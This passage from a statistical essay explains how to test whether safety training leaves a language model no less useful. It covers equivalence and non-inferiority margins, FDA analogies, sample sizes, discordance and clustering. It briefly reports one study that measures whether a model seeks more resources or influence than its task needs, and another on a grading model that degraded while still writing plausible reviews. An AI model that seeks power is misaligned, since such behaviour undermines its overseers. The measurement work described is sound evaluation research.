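An equivalence test also requires the new model not to be much better. The usual procedure, TOST, consists of two one-sided tests, with null hypotheses d ≤ −δ and d ≥ δ. The models are declared equivalent if both null hypotheses are rejected. Because both must be rejected, TOST is an intersection-union test and needs no correction for multiple testing.

Researchers usually run each of the two tests in TOST at an alpha of 0.05, which is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie between −δ and +δ. A model whose true loss equals the margin then has up to a 5% chance of passing, twice the chance under the non-inferiority rule above. Readers comparing two papers therefore need to know which interval each used.

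A non-inferiority test suits the claim that a safety method has not made a model less useful, because it allows for improvement. A model whose accuracy rose by 3 points, with an interval from +1.5 to +4.5, passes a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin but fails an equivalence test with the same margin. Equivalence tests are appropriate when a difference in either direction would be a problem, such as when a compressed copy should reproduce the original model or a system should work equally well for two groups of people.

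Even when a model passes an equivalence test, we learn little about its individual answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) compared models' accuracy on 433 questions in English and Persian and found it equivalent within 5 percentage points. Yet every model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other, and these differences nearly cancelled out. A safety method can likewise change many answers while leaving accuracy unchanged, which matters to anyone who has built a product on the old answers.

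Passing a non-inferiority test doesn't justify calling two models "equivalent". According to the FDA, a successful non-inferiority trial only rarely supports a claim that two drugs are equivalent or similar, and a trial designed to show equivalence usually needs a smaller margin.

### How drug trials choose the margin

In the FDA guidance, M1 is the entire effect that the older drug is assumed to have compared with no treatment. M2 is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept, and it can never be larger than M1. If a new drug is worse than the older one by more than M1, it may be no better than a placebo.

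Reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, was tested this way. In earlier trials, the older drug streptokinase had reduced mortality by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1 points. This more cautious figure became M1. The FDA judged that a new drug should keep at least half of the benefit, so M2 was 1.05 points. Reteplase's makers had to rule out 1.05 more deaths per 100 patients than with streptokinase, and they did.

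The choice of one half is partly a matter of convenience. The guidance acknowledges that requiring heart drugs to preserve more than half of the effect would usually make trials impractically large. For antibiotics, whose effects are often very large, margins of 10 to 15 percentage points are common. The FDA is strict about M1 but more flexible about M2, and it accepts a wider M2 if the new drug has fewer serious side effects. A drug might still be acceptable if its trial had to rule out losing 50% or more of the effect but could only rule out losing 52% or more.

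A margin only makes sense in relation to the effect it protects. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends a 2-point margin for accuracy differences between groups by pointing out that three large clinical trials used wider ones, including 8 points for a childhood pneumonia treatment and 12 for an HIV treatment. Two points may well be a sensible choice, but the comparison doesn't support it, because a pneumonia trial can't show how much worse a detector can acceptably perform for one group than for another.

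### Choosing one for a language model

The closest counterpart to M1 is the gain from the last model generation. Suppose the previous model scored 70% on a set of tasks and the current one scores 80%, with a 95% interval for the gain from 8 to 12 points. M1 is then 8 points. If a safety method lowers the score by more than that, users may be better off with the old model. Preserving half of those 8 points would give an M2 of 4 points.

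Developers can measure this gain by running the old model in the same test. But the rule gives generous margins where progress is fast and very small ones where it has stopped. If the last generation gained only half a point on a benchmark, a 2-point margin would allow the new model to be worse than the old one. M1 is therefore best used as an upper limit on the margin.

Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, applied the half-of-the-effect rule to image generators. They wanted to show that training with outside models scoring about one image in 32 was not much worse than training with an outside model scoring every image. Their stand-in for a placebo was training with no outside scores. On GenEval, which checks whether images match their prompts, one generator scored 56.0 after training with every image scored and 44.9 after training with no outside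 scores, so the margin was half the difference, or 5.55 points. Across two generators and two benchmarks, the margins ranged from 1.90 to 5.55 points, and the method with fewer outside scores passed all four comparisons.

The placebo, training with no outside scores, made these margins wider than they needed to be because it damaged the generator. Before this training, the generator scored 49.5 on GenEval. Measured from that score, the effect is only 6.5 points, and a margin of half the effect would be 3.25. The method that uses fewer outside scores would still pass all four comparisons with margins recalculated this way. A variant with outside scores for only one image in 64 passed under the published margins but would fail under the recalculated ones. For a safety method, using a poor model as the baseline for M1 would inflate the margin in the same way.

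The choice of margin can also take into account what users notice. A developer can show people pairs of answers from models whose scores differ by known amounts, without saying which model wrote which, and find the smallest gap at which they reliably prefer the better model. The choices should include "cannot tell", as they did when Chen and Pan asked people to compare images. However, users can't notice every loss that matters, since a wrong drug dose, for example, may look as convincing as a right one.

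The third consideration is the consequences of errors, which can be put into numbers. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and that a safety method reduces the share that get a harmful answer from 20% to 5%. It prevents 150 harmful answers. A 1-percentage-point loss of usefulness on the other 999,000 requests causes 9,990 failures. A 1-point margin therefore accepts up to about 67 failed ordinary tasks for each harmful answer prevented. That could be a good trade if the harmful answers help people make weapons and a bad one if they are mildly rude, so a developer needs to know which trade the margin implies before choosing it.

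A large safety gain can justify a loss of usefulness that users would notice. But the developer should then describe the model as safer but less useful, and state the size of the loss, because most readers would not call such a model "no less useful".

The same margin in percentage points can also allow very different relative increases in errors, depending on the model's starting accuracy. A fall from 95% to 93% raises errors by 40%, while a fall from 50% to 48% raises them by only 4%. The FDA faces a similar problem when death rates decline, because a margin in percentage points taken from old trials may be larger than the drug's whole effect today. For some later clot-dissolving drugs, it has used ratios instead. For a model that is already very accurate, a limit on the relative increase in errors is often easier to defend.

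### Margins in recent papers

A common choice of margin is 5 points in either direction. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, fixed this margin before the main experiment and acknowledged that it was the researcher's judgement and not based on an outside standard. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, used the same margin in a study where 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers followed expert ones. Eight models had similar ratings, and all 28 pairs among them were equivalent within 5 points, but with a margin of 3 points, only 24 pairs were equivalent on the same data.

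Two other papers used 2 points and registered the figure in advance. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, registered it for one comparison and kept it for every later comparison of accuracy. Keeping the same margin prevents researchers from picking a convenient one each time. One reason given for 2 points is that it is the smallest margin a paired comparison of that size could show, but this doesn't explain why a loss of 1.9 points would be acceptable.

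*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) used the same margin to audit other researchers' claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, and repeated the analysis with margins of 1 and 3 points. The plan was to use a claim's own margin where it stated one, but the analysis program instead treated the largest loss a source reported as its stated margin. Reporting losses of up to 1.4 points does not mean that a 1.4-point loss is acceptable, and a margin based on observed losses grows with those losses.

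Some researchers calculate a bound from the data and let readers judge whether it is acceptable. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Kaplan also gives 5 points as a reference and states that this value was not fixed before the measurements.

| How the authors chose the margin | Example | What a good result supports |
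|---|---|---|
| Half of a measured effect | Chen and Pan, 1.90 to 5.55 points | The method keeps at least half of that effect |
| Judgement before the main experiment | Yuan, 5 points | The change is under 5 points, which the reader may or may not find small |
| Registered once, then reused | *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2 points | Any loss is under 2 points, by the same standard in each comparison |
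| No margin, only a bound from the data | Kaplan | The change is probably no larger than the bound, with no verdict on whether that is acceptable |

### Choosing the margin after seeing the data

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should stop testing against fixed margins because hardly anyone can justify a particular one. They would instead report an upper bound that the true effect falls below with probability at least 1 − α. In the example with 2,000 questions, the bound on the loss at α = 0.025 is 1.5 points, which is the lower end of the 95% interval with its sign reversed.

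The argument for reporting an upper bound on the loss of usefulness is that readers use the result for different decisions. A pass or fail at one margin is enough only for someone whose decision depends on that exact margin. Someone who knows only that a model passed at 2 points, for example, can't tell whether the loss is below 1 point. A bound lets each reader work out the worst plausible harm for their own use. If harm grows with the size of the loss, the harm calculated at the bound is an upper limit that holds with the same probability as the bound, whatever decision the reader makes.

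This guarantee requires the researcher to choose α in advance. It fails if they calculate bounds at 99%, 95% and 90% confidence and then report whichever one is below 2 points. Koobs and Koning solve this problem with e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so its chance of reaching 40 under the null hypothesis is at most 1 in 40. For each possible loss Δ, the researcher calculates an e-value against the hypothesis that the true loss is at least Δ. The bound at level α is the smallest Δ whose e-value reaches 1/α.

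When the bounds are calculated from e-values, they are valid at every α at once, so a reader can choose α after seeing the data. The guarantee is that the probability of error divided by the chosen α has an expected value of at most 1. However, the bound at any single level is looser. In the example, a simple e-value that compares "no loss" with "a loss of Δ" gives a bound of about 2.0 points at α = 0.025, where the ordinary bound was 1.5. Researchers can also combine e-values by multiplying them across independent studies, or by averaging them when the studies overlap.

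The idea of reporting a bound goes back to the 1970s, and critics have objected to treating it as a test. Campbell and Gustafson pointed out in 2021 that such a test always rejects a loss as large as the bound, because the bound is defined that way. Ng noted in 2003 that an identical repeat of the experiment would reject that loss only half the time, because the second bound is as likely to be above the first as below it. Koobs and Koning accept both points but think they miss the purpose of reporting a bound, which is to inform decisions.

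Whether the margin must be set in advance depends on the claim. "The loss is probably below 2.8 points" is sound even if nobody named a margin beforehand. But "the model is no less useful" depends on how much loss is acceptable, and a developer who sees a bound of 2.8 and then decides that 3 points is acceptable would probably have accepted 4 if the bound had been 3.8. When a trial fails to show superiority, the FDA does not consider it sufficient for the sponsor to choose a non-inferiority margin after seeing the results. A developer making the joint claim should set the margin in advance, preferably in a public plan, and also report the bound so that readers can apply stricter standards.

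### Evaluations that would pass any model

A model can pass a non-inferiority test because the evaluation couldn't have detected a loss of usefulness. An evaluation that can detect a loss of the relevant size has assay sensitivity. Drug researchers worry about assay sensitivity because even effective drugs often show no effect in trials. According to the FDA, of more than 30 trials of beta-blockers after heart attacks, only a small number showed a significant benefit. If such a trial compared two drugs and found no difference, it would be unclear whether both had worked or neither had.

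On a saturated benchmark, even a badly damaged model may get most of the questions right, so a serious loss on the few hard ones barely changes the overall score. Aledhari and colleagues note that many established benchmarks are saturated, with several models above 90% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Adding equally easy questions would narrow the confidence interval, but the score would still mostly measure performance on easy questions.

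A poor scoring method can also make different models look alike. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, examined language models that score research proposals. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals shrank by about two thirds. The updated model still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone reading a few of its reviews would have seen nothing wrong. If a developer used this judge to compare a model before and after safety training, the average scores would probably be almost equal even if the new model wrote much worse proposals. The same judge still discriminated well on code reviews, so a developer has to check a judge on the kind of material it will score.

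Careless work can help a non-inferiority claim succeed, because errors tend to make the treatments look similar. In a superiority trial, researchers have a reason to avoid the same errors, which tend to hide a real benefit. For language models, such errors include cutting off long answers too early and using a prompt format that neither model handles well. The FDA warns that researchers usually can't correct for poor trial quality afterwards.

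A positive control, a model known to be degraded, can show whether the test would detect a loss of usefulness. If the control passes the same test as the new model, the new model's pass is no evidence that it is still as useful. Developers can use a smaller model from the same family, a heavily compressed copy, or a copy trained to refuse too much. They can also replace a known share of correct answers with wrong ones. This creates a loss of exactly known size, but it checks only the scoring and the sample size, not whether the questions are hard enough to reveal that a model is weaker. Evidence that a control model is worse has to come from a separate source, such as a harder test or human ratings.

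Kaplan built a test of this kind, although for a safety-related outcome. The study trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 medical questions in which a chosen share of the answers was harmful. It measured how often the model turned down opportunities to gain more resources or influence than its task required. Two samples from the same model differed by 0.6 points on average, so the test found almost no change where none existed. The test also detected a change in the positive control. After training on harmful answers only, the model chose the aligned answer 12.1 points less often than a copy trained on correct answers, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.5.

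The test still missed a large change. When 75% of the training answers were harmful, the measured change was −1.2 points, with an interval from −3.2 to +1.4, which would pass as equivalent with a 5-point margin. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning and repeated the measurement, the same model was 30.4 points worse.

A control that is much worse than anything the developer is worried about can give false reassurance. With a 2-point margin, a useful set of controls would include one whose true loss is around 4 points as well as one that is clearly broken. Developers should also run the controls under every setting users will have, including different amounts of reasoning.

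### Losses that add up over releases

If a developer compares every release with the one before it and uses a 1-point margin, ten releases can pass while losing almost 10 points in total. A total loss that large is unlikely, because a model whose loss is close to the margin usually fails. But a release that loses half a point will almost always pass if the test is large enough, and ten such releases make the model 5 points worse. Medical researchers call this biocreep, in which a slightly worse drug becomes the standard treatment and the next drug only has to be nearly as good as that one.

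The solution is to also compare every release with a fixed reference and set a margin for the total loss. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures the alignment tax against the model as it was before the first of several stages of safety training. The reference should already be able to follow instructions, because a raw model that only continues text is too easy to match on many tasks. The last version before the first safety update is usually a good choice.

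The developer has to keep the reference model and rerun it each time on the same questions with the same settings, since its old score may not be comparable. Testing against the previous release is still worthwhile because it catches a sudden loss that the total margin would allow. If a release must pass both tests, each test can use the full alpha.

A fixed reference works best when the releases differ only in their safety training. Suppose other improvements add 6 points to the usefulness score over a year while safety updates subtract 5. The latest model then scores 1 point above the reference, so the test shows no loss. To measure how much the safety updates reduced usefulness, the developer needs a version of the latest model without them.

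### A study with three tasks and a 5-point margin

Yuan used TOST as the main test of whether direct preference optimisation reduces a model's abilities, and knew of no earlier study of this training method that had registered such a test in advance. The method trains a model on pairs of answers, making the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on 549 pairs, with an added term that keeps the preferred answers likely. In about two thirds of the pairs, the preferred answer was a long analysis and the rejected answer was a shortened copy without its figures and dates. In the others, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool.

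Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run. Pilot runs had used two of the seeds before the plan was final, so six gave new results. Each trained model did three tasks based on company filings, with 160 questions per task. The tasks were extraction (copying three details from a passage), tool use (writing a structured command), and routing (assigning a request to one of five categories).

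A task counted as equivalent only if its 90% intervals across training runs and across questions both lay within 5 points of zero. At least seven of the eight runs also had to be within 5 points individually.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change | Interval across runs | Interval across questions | Runs within 5 points | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −2.07 to +0.98 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 | Yes |
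| Tool command | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 | No |

The tool task shows why Yuan needed both intervals. The interval across runs accounts for the variation expected if someone repeated the training and used the same 160 questions, and it lies within the margin. But five questions accounted for 28 of the 45 losses, and another set might contain more questions of that kind. The interval across questions allows for this, and it extends just past −5.

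Routing got worse in every run, by 17 to 45 points. Partway through training, the models often invented categories, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. By the end they did this less, but they more often chose the wrong one of the five real categories. An average over the three tasks would have shown a loss of about 11 points, which does not match the result on any of them.

In a pilot run, Yuan also found a scoring error that would have produced a false alarm, and set a new scoring rule before the main experiment. Under the original rule, accuracy on extraction at one point midway through training averaged only 61.6% across the eight runs. Many of the answers marked wrong said "1" where the answer key said "Item 1", or differed in similar ways. Under the new rule, which ignored such differences, accuracy was 98.8%.

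Yuan credits both the improved scoring and the equivalence test with preventing a false conclusion, but the scoring deserves nearly all of the credit, because an equivalence test on the uncorrected scores would also have reported a failure. Whether the correction is right depends on how the output is used. A person reading it won't mind seeing "1" instead of "Item 1", but a program that looks for the exact text may stop working.

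The result is good evidence that this training lowered the extraction score by less than 5 points. It doesn't support a 2-point margin, because the interval across runs reaches −2.07. At least 81 of the 160 questions also involved the same company and section of a filing as some training pair, so the score might have fallen more on unfamiliar companies.

The study provides little evidence about safety methods. It had no safety endpoint, and it trained preferences about style and tool choice, not harmful requests. It tested one small model on three tasks with strict output formats and updated only 0.034% of the model's parameters, so the results can't show how refusal training affects open-ended writing or a much larger model. They do show that the same training can ruin performance on one task while barely changing it on another.

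## How many test items and training runs are needed

Yuan's experiment could show that the loss on one task was under 5 points, but not that it was under 2. A developer can calculate beforehand how many questions and runs they need to test a given margin, starting from how often the two models disagree.

### The standard error of a paired difference

Suppose a comparator and a safety-trained model answer the same 2,000 questions, with these results.

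| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comparator right | 1,480 | 125 |
| Comparator wrong | 115 | 280 |

Score each question +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the comparator is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy, (115 − 125)/2,000 = −0.5 points. The squared score is 1 where the models disagree and 0 where they agree, so the average squared score is the discordance rate q, here 240/2,000 = 0.12. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average. Dividing it by the number of questions and taking the square root gives the standard error:

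SE = √((q − d̂²) / n).

This is the earlier formula in another form. The standard error here is 0.77 points and the 95% interval runs from −2.02 to +1.02, so the model narrowly fails with a 2-point margin. The model in the previous section that lost 60 questions and gained 50 had the same half-point drop on the same number of questions, but it passed because its discordance rate was only 0.055.

The term d̂² is tiny (0.000025 in the example), so for a given number of questions, precision depends almost entirely on discordance. The difficulty of the questions only limits how high discordance can be. For instance, two models that are both 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of the questions.

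*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) is the starting point for much of the recent work on error bars for language models. It treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population and recommends analysing differences question by question. Someone who had only the two accuracy scores, 80.25% and 79.75%, would have to treat them as unrelated samples, which would raise the standard error of the difference from 0.77 to 1.26 points.

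### From the standard error to a number of questions

The new model passes if the observed change is above −δ by at least z_α standard errors, where δ is the margin and z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided alpha of 0.05 or 1.96 for 0.025. If the true change is zero, the observed change varies around zero. To pass with the desired power, the test needs a further z_power standard errors of room, which is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. The margin must therefore equal (z_α + z_power) × SE. Substituting √(q/n) for SE and solving for n gives

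n = (z_α + z_power)² × q / δ².

With a discordance rate of 0.12, a 2-point margin, a one-sided alpha of 0.05 and 80% power, the test needs 1,855 questions. With an alpha of 0.025 and 90% power, it needs about 3,150. The joint claim needs the larger number, because two independent tests must each have about 90% power to have an 80% chance of both passing. The number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a 1-point margin would raise 3,150 to about 12,600.

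The safety test usually needs far fewer items. For a superiority test, the expected improvement replaces the margin, and its square is now large enough that it must be subtracted when calculating the variance. Suppose a method reduces harmful answers from 20% of prompts to 10%, with answers to 12% of prompts becoming harmless and answers to 2% becoming harmful. At the same alpha and power, the test needs 10.5 × (0.14 − 0.01) / 0.10², or about 140 prompts, while the usefulness test needs more than 20 times as many items.

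### Measured discordance rates

A developer needs an estimate of discordance before running the test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* collected discordance rates from 1,707 published comparisons, each between a model and its compressed copy on one task, and calculated how many questions each benchmark would need. The table gives its results at the median discordance rate for six benchmarks and for all comparisons combined. The last column recalculates the 2-point requirement for the stricter standard.

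| Benchmark | Median discordance | 1-point margin | 2-point margin | 3-point margin | 2 points, alpha 0.025, 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 0.034 | 2,076 | 519 | 231 | 880 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 0.044 | 2,721 | 681 | 303 | 1,160 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.045 | 2,777 | 695 | 309 | 1,180 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.048 | 2,993 | 749 | 333 | 1,270 |
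| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 0.092 | 5,661 | 1,416 | 629 | 2,410 |
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 0.140 | 8,656 | 2,164 | 962 | 3,680 |
| All comparisons | 0.120 | 7,420 | 1,855 | 825 | 3,150 |

GPQA requires only about a third as many questions as MMLU because the compressed models changed fewer of their answers on it. This is true even though GPQA is harder, with a median accuracy of 37% for the uncompressed models, against 49% on MMLU. Without pairing, the requirement for all comparisons together would be 7,722 questions instead of 1,855.

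Discordance can be high even when accuracy changes little, because gains and losses can cancel out. In 145 of the comparisons, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, yet in half of these they disagreed on at least 7.2% of the questions.

The study labels its counts as the number needed to show equivalence with 80% power, but they are the counts for non-inferiority. Its appendix on the method correctly explains why z_α should be one-sided, but the formula allows for failure at only one limit, and an equivalence test can fail at either. If the true difference is zero, 80% power leaves a 10% chance of failing at each limit, so z_power must be 1.28 instead of 0.84. This raises the requirement from 1,855 questions to about 2,570. With 1,855, the equivalence test would pass only 60% of the time. Every count in the tables needs to be about 39% higher for equivalence, but the counts are correct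 for a claim that a model is no less useful, at an alpha of 0.05.

Planning around the median is also optimistic, because half of the comparisons had higher discordance. At the 75th percentile of all comparisons, where discordance is 0.225, the requirement rises to 3,478 questions, or about 5,900 at the stricter standard.

All these rates come from compressed models, and safety training may change more or fewer answers. A developer can best estimate the rate with a pilot, by running both models on a few hundred questions and counting the disagreements. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for developers without a pilot. Across many pairs of models with similar scores, the variance of the paired difference was close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For a model that is 80% accurate, this gives a discordance rate of about 0.16, which requires about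 4,200 questions at the stricter standard.

Wang's rule describes pairs of models in general, whereas a compressed copy answers much more like its original. This is why the rule, which makes the number of questions needed seem to depend on accuracy, appears to conflict with the comparison of GPQA and MMLU. In all eleven benchmark families of the compression study, the rule's estimate of discordance is higher than the median observed. A safety-trained model is also a modified copy, so the rule will probably overstate the number of questions needed to test it, which is safer than understating it.

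### If there is a real loss

The counts so far assume that the safety method costs nothing. If the true loss is L, the test has to distinguish it from the margin, and the distance between them is only δ − L:

n = (z_α + z_power)² × (q − L²) / (δ − L)².

The table uses a discordance rate of 0.12 and a 2-point margin. The last column shows what happens to a developer who assumed no loss and tested on 3,150 questions.

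| True change in accuracy | Questions needed, alpha 0.05, 80% power | Questions needed, alpha 0.025, 90% power | Chance of passing with 3,150 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 point | 820 | 1,400 | over 99% |
| 0 | 1,855 | 3,150 | 90% |
| −0.5 | 3,300 | 5,600 | 68% |
| −1.0 | 7,400 | 12,600 | 37% |
| −1.5 | 29,600 | 50,300 | 13% |

A developer who expects a loss of half a point should plan for 5,600 questions. Safety methods often cause a small loss, so a test sized for zero loss, which needs the fewest questions, will fail many acceptable models. A developer who can't run 5,600 questions can still run a smaller test and report the upper bound on the loss without claiming to have met the margin.

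### Asking each question several times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even one model run twice will disagree with itself on some questions. Discordance therefore has two sources. The models differ in how likely they are to answer each question correctly, and each answer also varies by chance. Averaging K answers per question reduces only the chance part. In Miller's notation, the quantity that replaces q in the formula is

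ω² + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K,

where ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' average scores, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances of each model's repeated answers.

Suppose the discordance rate is 0.12, with 0.08 due to chance and 0.04 due to lasting differences. Meeting the stricter standard then takes 3,150 questions with one answer each, or about 1,580 with four answers each. More repetition can't reduce the number of questions below 1,050. Four answers to each of 1,580 questions also make about 6,300 answers per model, twice as many as with one answer per question. Repetition is therefore worthwhile if good questions are scarce, but new questions are a better use of compute if questions are plentiful and compute is the main constraint.

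Wang measured both parts for many model pairs and found that the chance part was typically larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Either pairing or averaging over several answers per problem lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, so the relative size of the two parts could be different for refusals.

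Running the whole test several times and reporting how much the score varies measures only the chance variation between runs. It doesn't measure how much the score would change with different questions, and the spread could be near zero for a model that always gives the same answers.

Developers sometimes try to remove the chance part by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Miller advises against this. In one example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero turns every question into a certain success or a certain failure. That triples the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove. Lowering the temperature also tests the model at a setting that users may not have.

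### Questions that come in groups

The formulas assume that questions are independent, but many tests contain several questions about one passage, translations of one question, or variants of one template. If a model does well on one member of a group, it will tend to do well on the others, so each adds less information than a fresh question. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the products of the deviations within each group:

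SE = √(Σ over groups of (sum of the group's deviations)²) / n.

For two models, each deviation is the question's score (+1, 0 or −1) minus the average score. When Miller applied the single-model version to real results, the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

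A simpler formula for planning accounts for grouping by multiplying the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per group and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same group. With ten questions per group and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and the 3,150 questions become about 6,000.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked such predictions against real results. One benchmark generates mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers in templates. Across random draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, but 9.2 points when ten came from each of ten templates. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. On a benchmark of software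 repairs, the correlation within a code repository was only 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave only about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random.

The usual corrections fail when there are few groups. The cluster bootstrap recalculates the result many times on random resamples of whole groups. Its 95% intervals contained the true score only 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two repositories, and never with one. Qiu got better results by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier models' results on the same benchmark. Widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the factor above brought coverage to between 93% and 98%.

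These figures describe one model's score, but a comparison of two models depends on how gains and losses cluster within templates. If a template is equally hard for both models, its difficulty cancels out. But safety training can easily cause clustered losses, because a model that starts refusing one question about killing a computer process will probably refuse its paraphrases too. A developer should therefore estimate ρ from the differences between the two models' scores on each item.

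Tests of over-refusal and other safety-related behaviour often use paraphrases. Kaplan wrote six versions of each of 30 questions about accepting more resources or influence, and treated the 30 questions, not the 180 versions, as the independent units. Repeated answers to one question also form a single group.

### Uncertainty that more questions cannot reduce

A score can also depend on how the instructions are worded and which AI model grades the answers. If the developer uses a single wording and a single judge, adding questions does not reduce the uncertainty from those choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates that in applications to safety and ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included these sources of uncertainty.

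In the safety application, three AI judges rated 141 responses from four models. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only about 5% more.

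Messing's correction is probably too large for a comparison of two models that share a judge and a wording, because a judge that is strict with both hardly affects the difference between them. Messing's intervals also allow for judges outside the panel, and in simulations they were wider than necessary for claims about only the judges used. Kaplan used the same judge to compare models before and after training, and found that most of the noise came from the tested model's variability and that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would.

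Pairing may not remove all of the effect of wording, because one model may be more sensitive to it than the other. In Messing's data, accuracy on MMLU ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, a spread of 1.4 points. If the comparator's score came from an old report that used a different wording, the change in wording alone could account for most of a 2-point margin. Developers should run both models with the same wording, then repeat the comparison with a few other wordings to see whether the difference between the models changes.

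### Small tests

The intervals in this section rely on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores to see how well such intervals work with little data. For a single model with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse on smaller tests, and when a model got everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrank to a single point. Ordinary bootstrap intervals had similar problems, and clustered standard errors were also unreliable in small tests.

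In a paired comparison, the number of disagreements matters more than the number of questions, so even 1,000 questions are a small sample if the models disagree on only five. With one disagreement, the normal interval is hardly more reliable than in the earlier case with none. Suppose the new model misses one of 100 questions that the old model got right, and gains none. The normal interval for the difference runs from −2.95 to +0.95 percentage points, so the new model passes with a 3-point margin, although the exact upper limit on the rate of such losses is 5.4%.

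For a single proportion, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100% and keeps a sensible width when the score is near either limit, or a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a starting assumption about the score. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian method that takes the pairing into account. They give no fixed number of questions above which the normal interval is safe. A developer who is unsure can calculate both the normal interval and a recommended alternative, which takes almost no computing compared with running the models.

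*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that can do much of this analysis. It takes a table of per-question results and produces paired tests, exact intervals for single scores and cluster bootstraps. For a non-inferiority test, the user needs the program's interval, not its p-value. The interval for a paired difference comes from a bootstrap, so it has the weaknesses that Bowyer and colleagues found in small samples. The program's standard sample-size formula treats the models' results as unrelated, so it usually overestimates how many questions a paired test needs.

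### One trained model or a training method

A developer who wants to release a particular checkpoint, meaning one saved version of a trained model, needs only enough questions. Other runs of the same training are irrelevant because users will never meet them. A paper that proposes a training method makes a broader claim, since readers will run the training themselves with different random seeds and get different models. If s is the standard deviation of the change in accuracy across runs, R the number of runs, and v the variance across questions of the change averaged over runs, then

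SE² ≈ s²/R + v/n.

Adding questions shrinks only the second term. A single run gives no information about s, however many questions the test has.

The compression study shows how large the variation between runs can be. It compressed four models with two methods, GPTQ and AWQ, that simplify a model based on a random sample of text. Each method was run on each model with five different samples. On MMLU, which has more than 14,000 questions, the choice of questions contributed a standard error of about 0.4 points to each model's score, while scores varied across the five samples with a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points. The higher-scoring method depended on the sample in five of the eight pairings of a model with a benchmark. The ranking was more stable when scores were averaged over all five samples. In six of the eight pairings, it reversed in fewer than 5% of bootstrap resamples.

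These numbers come from compression runs, so they do not apply to safety training. The variation there may be larger, as it was on the routing task in Yuan's experiment.

With few runs, the estimate of s is uncertain, so a 95% interval needs a larger multiplier than 1.96. The multiplier is 4.30 with three runs, 2.78 with five and 2.36 with eight. Suppose the observed standard deviation across runs is 1 point and the test has so many questions that the second term is negligible. The interval then extends 2.5 points on either side of the average with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.8 with eight. With a 2-point margin, the method would fail after three runs even if the average change were exactly zero. If the standard deviation were 2 points, it would also fail after five.

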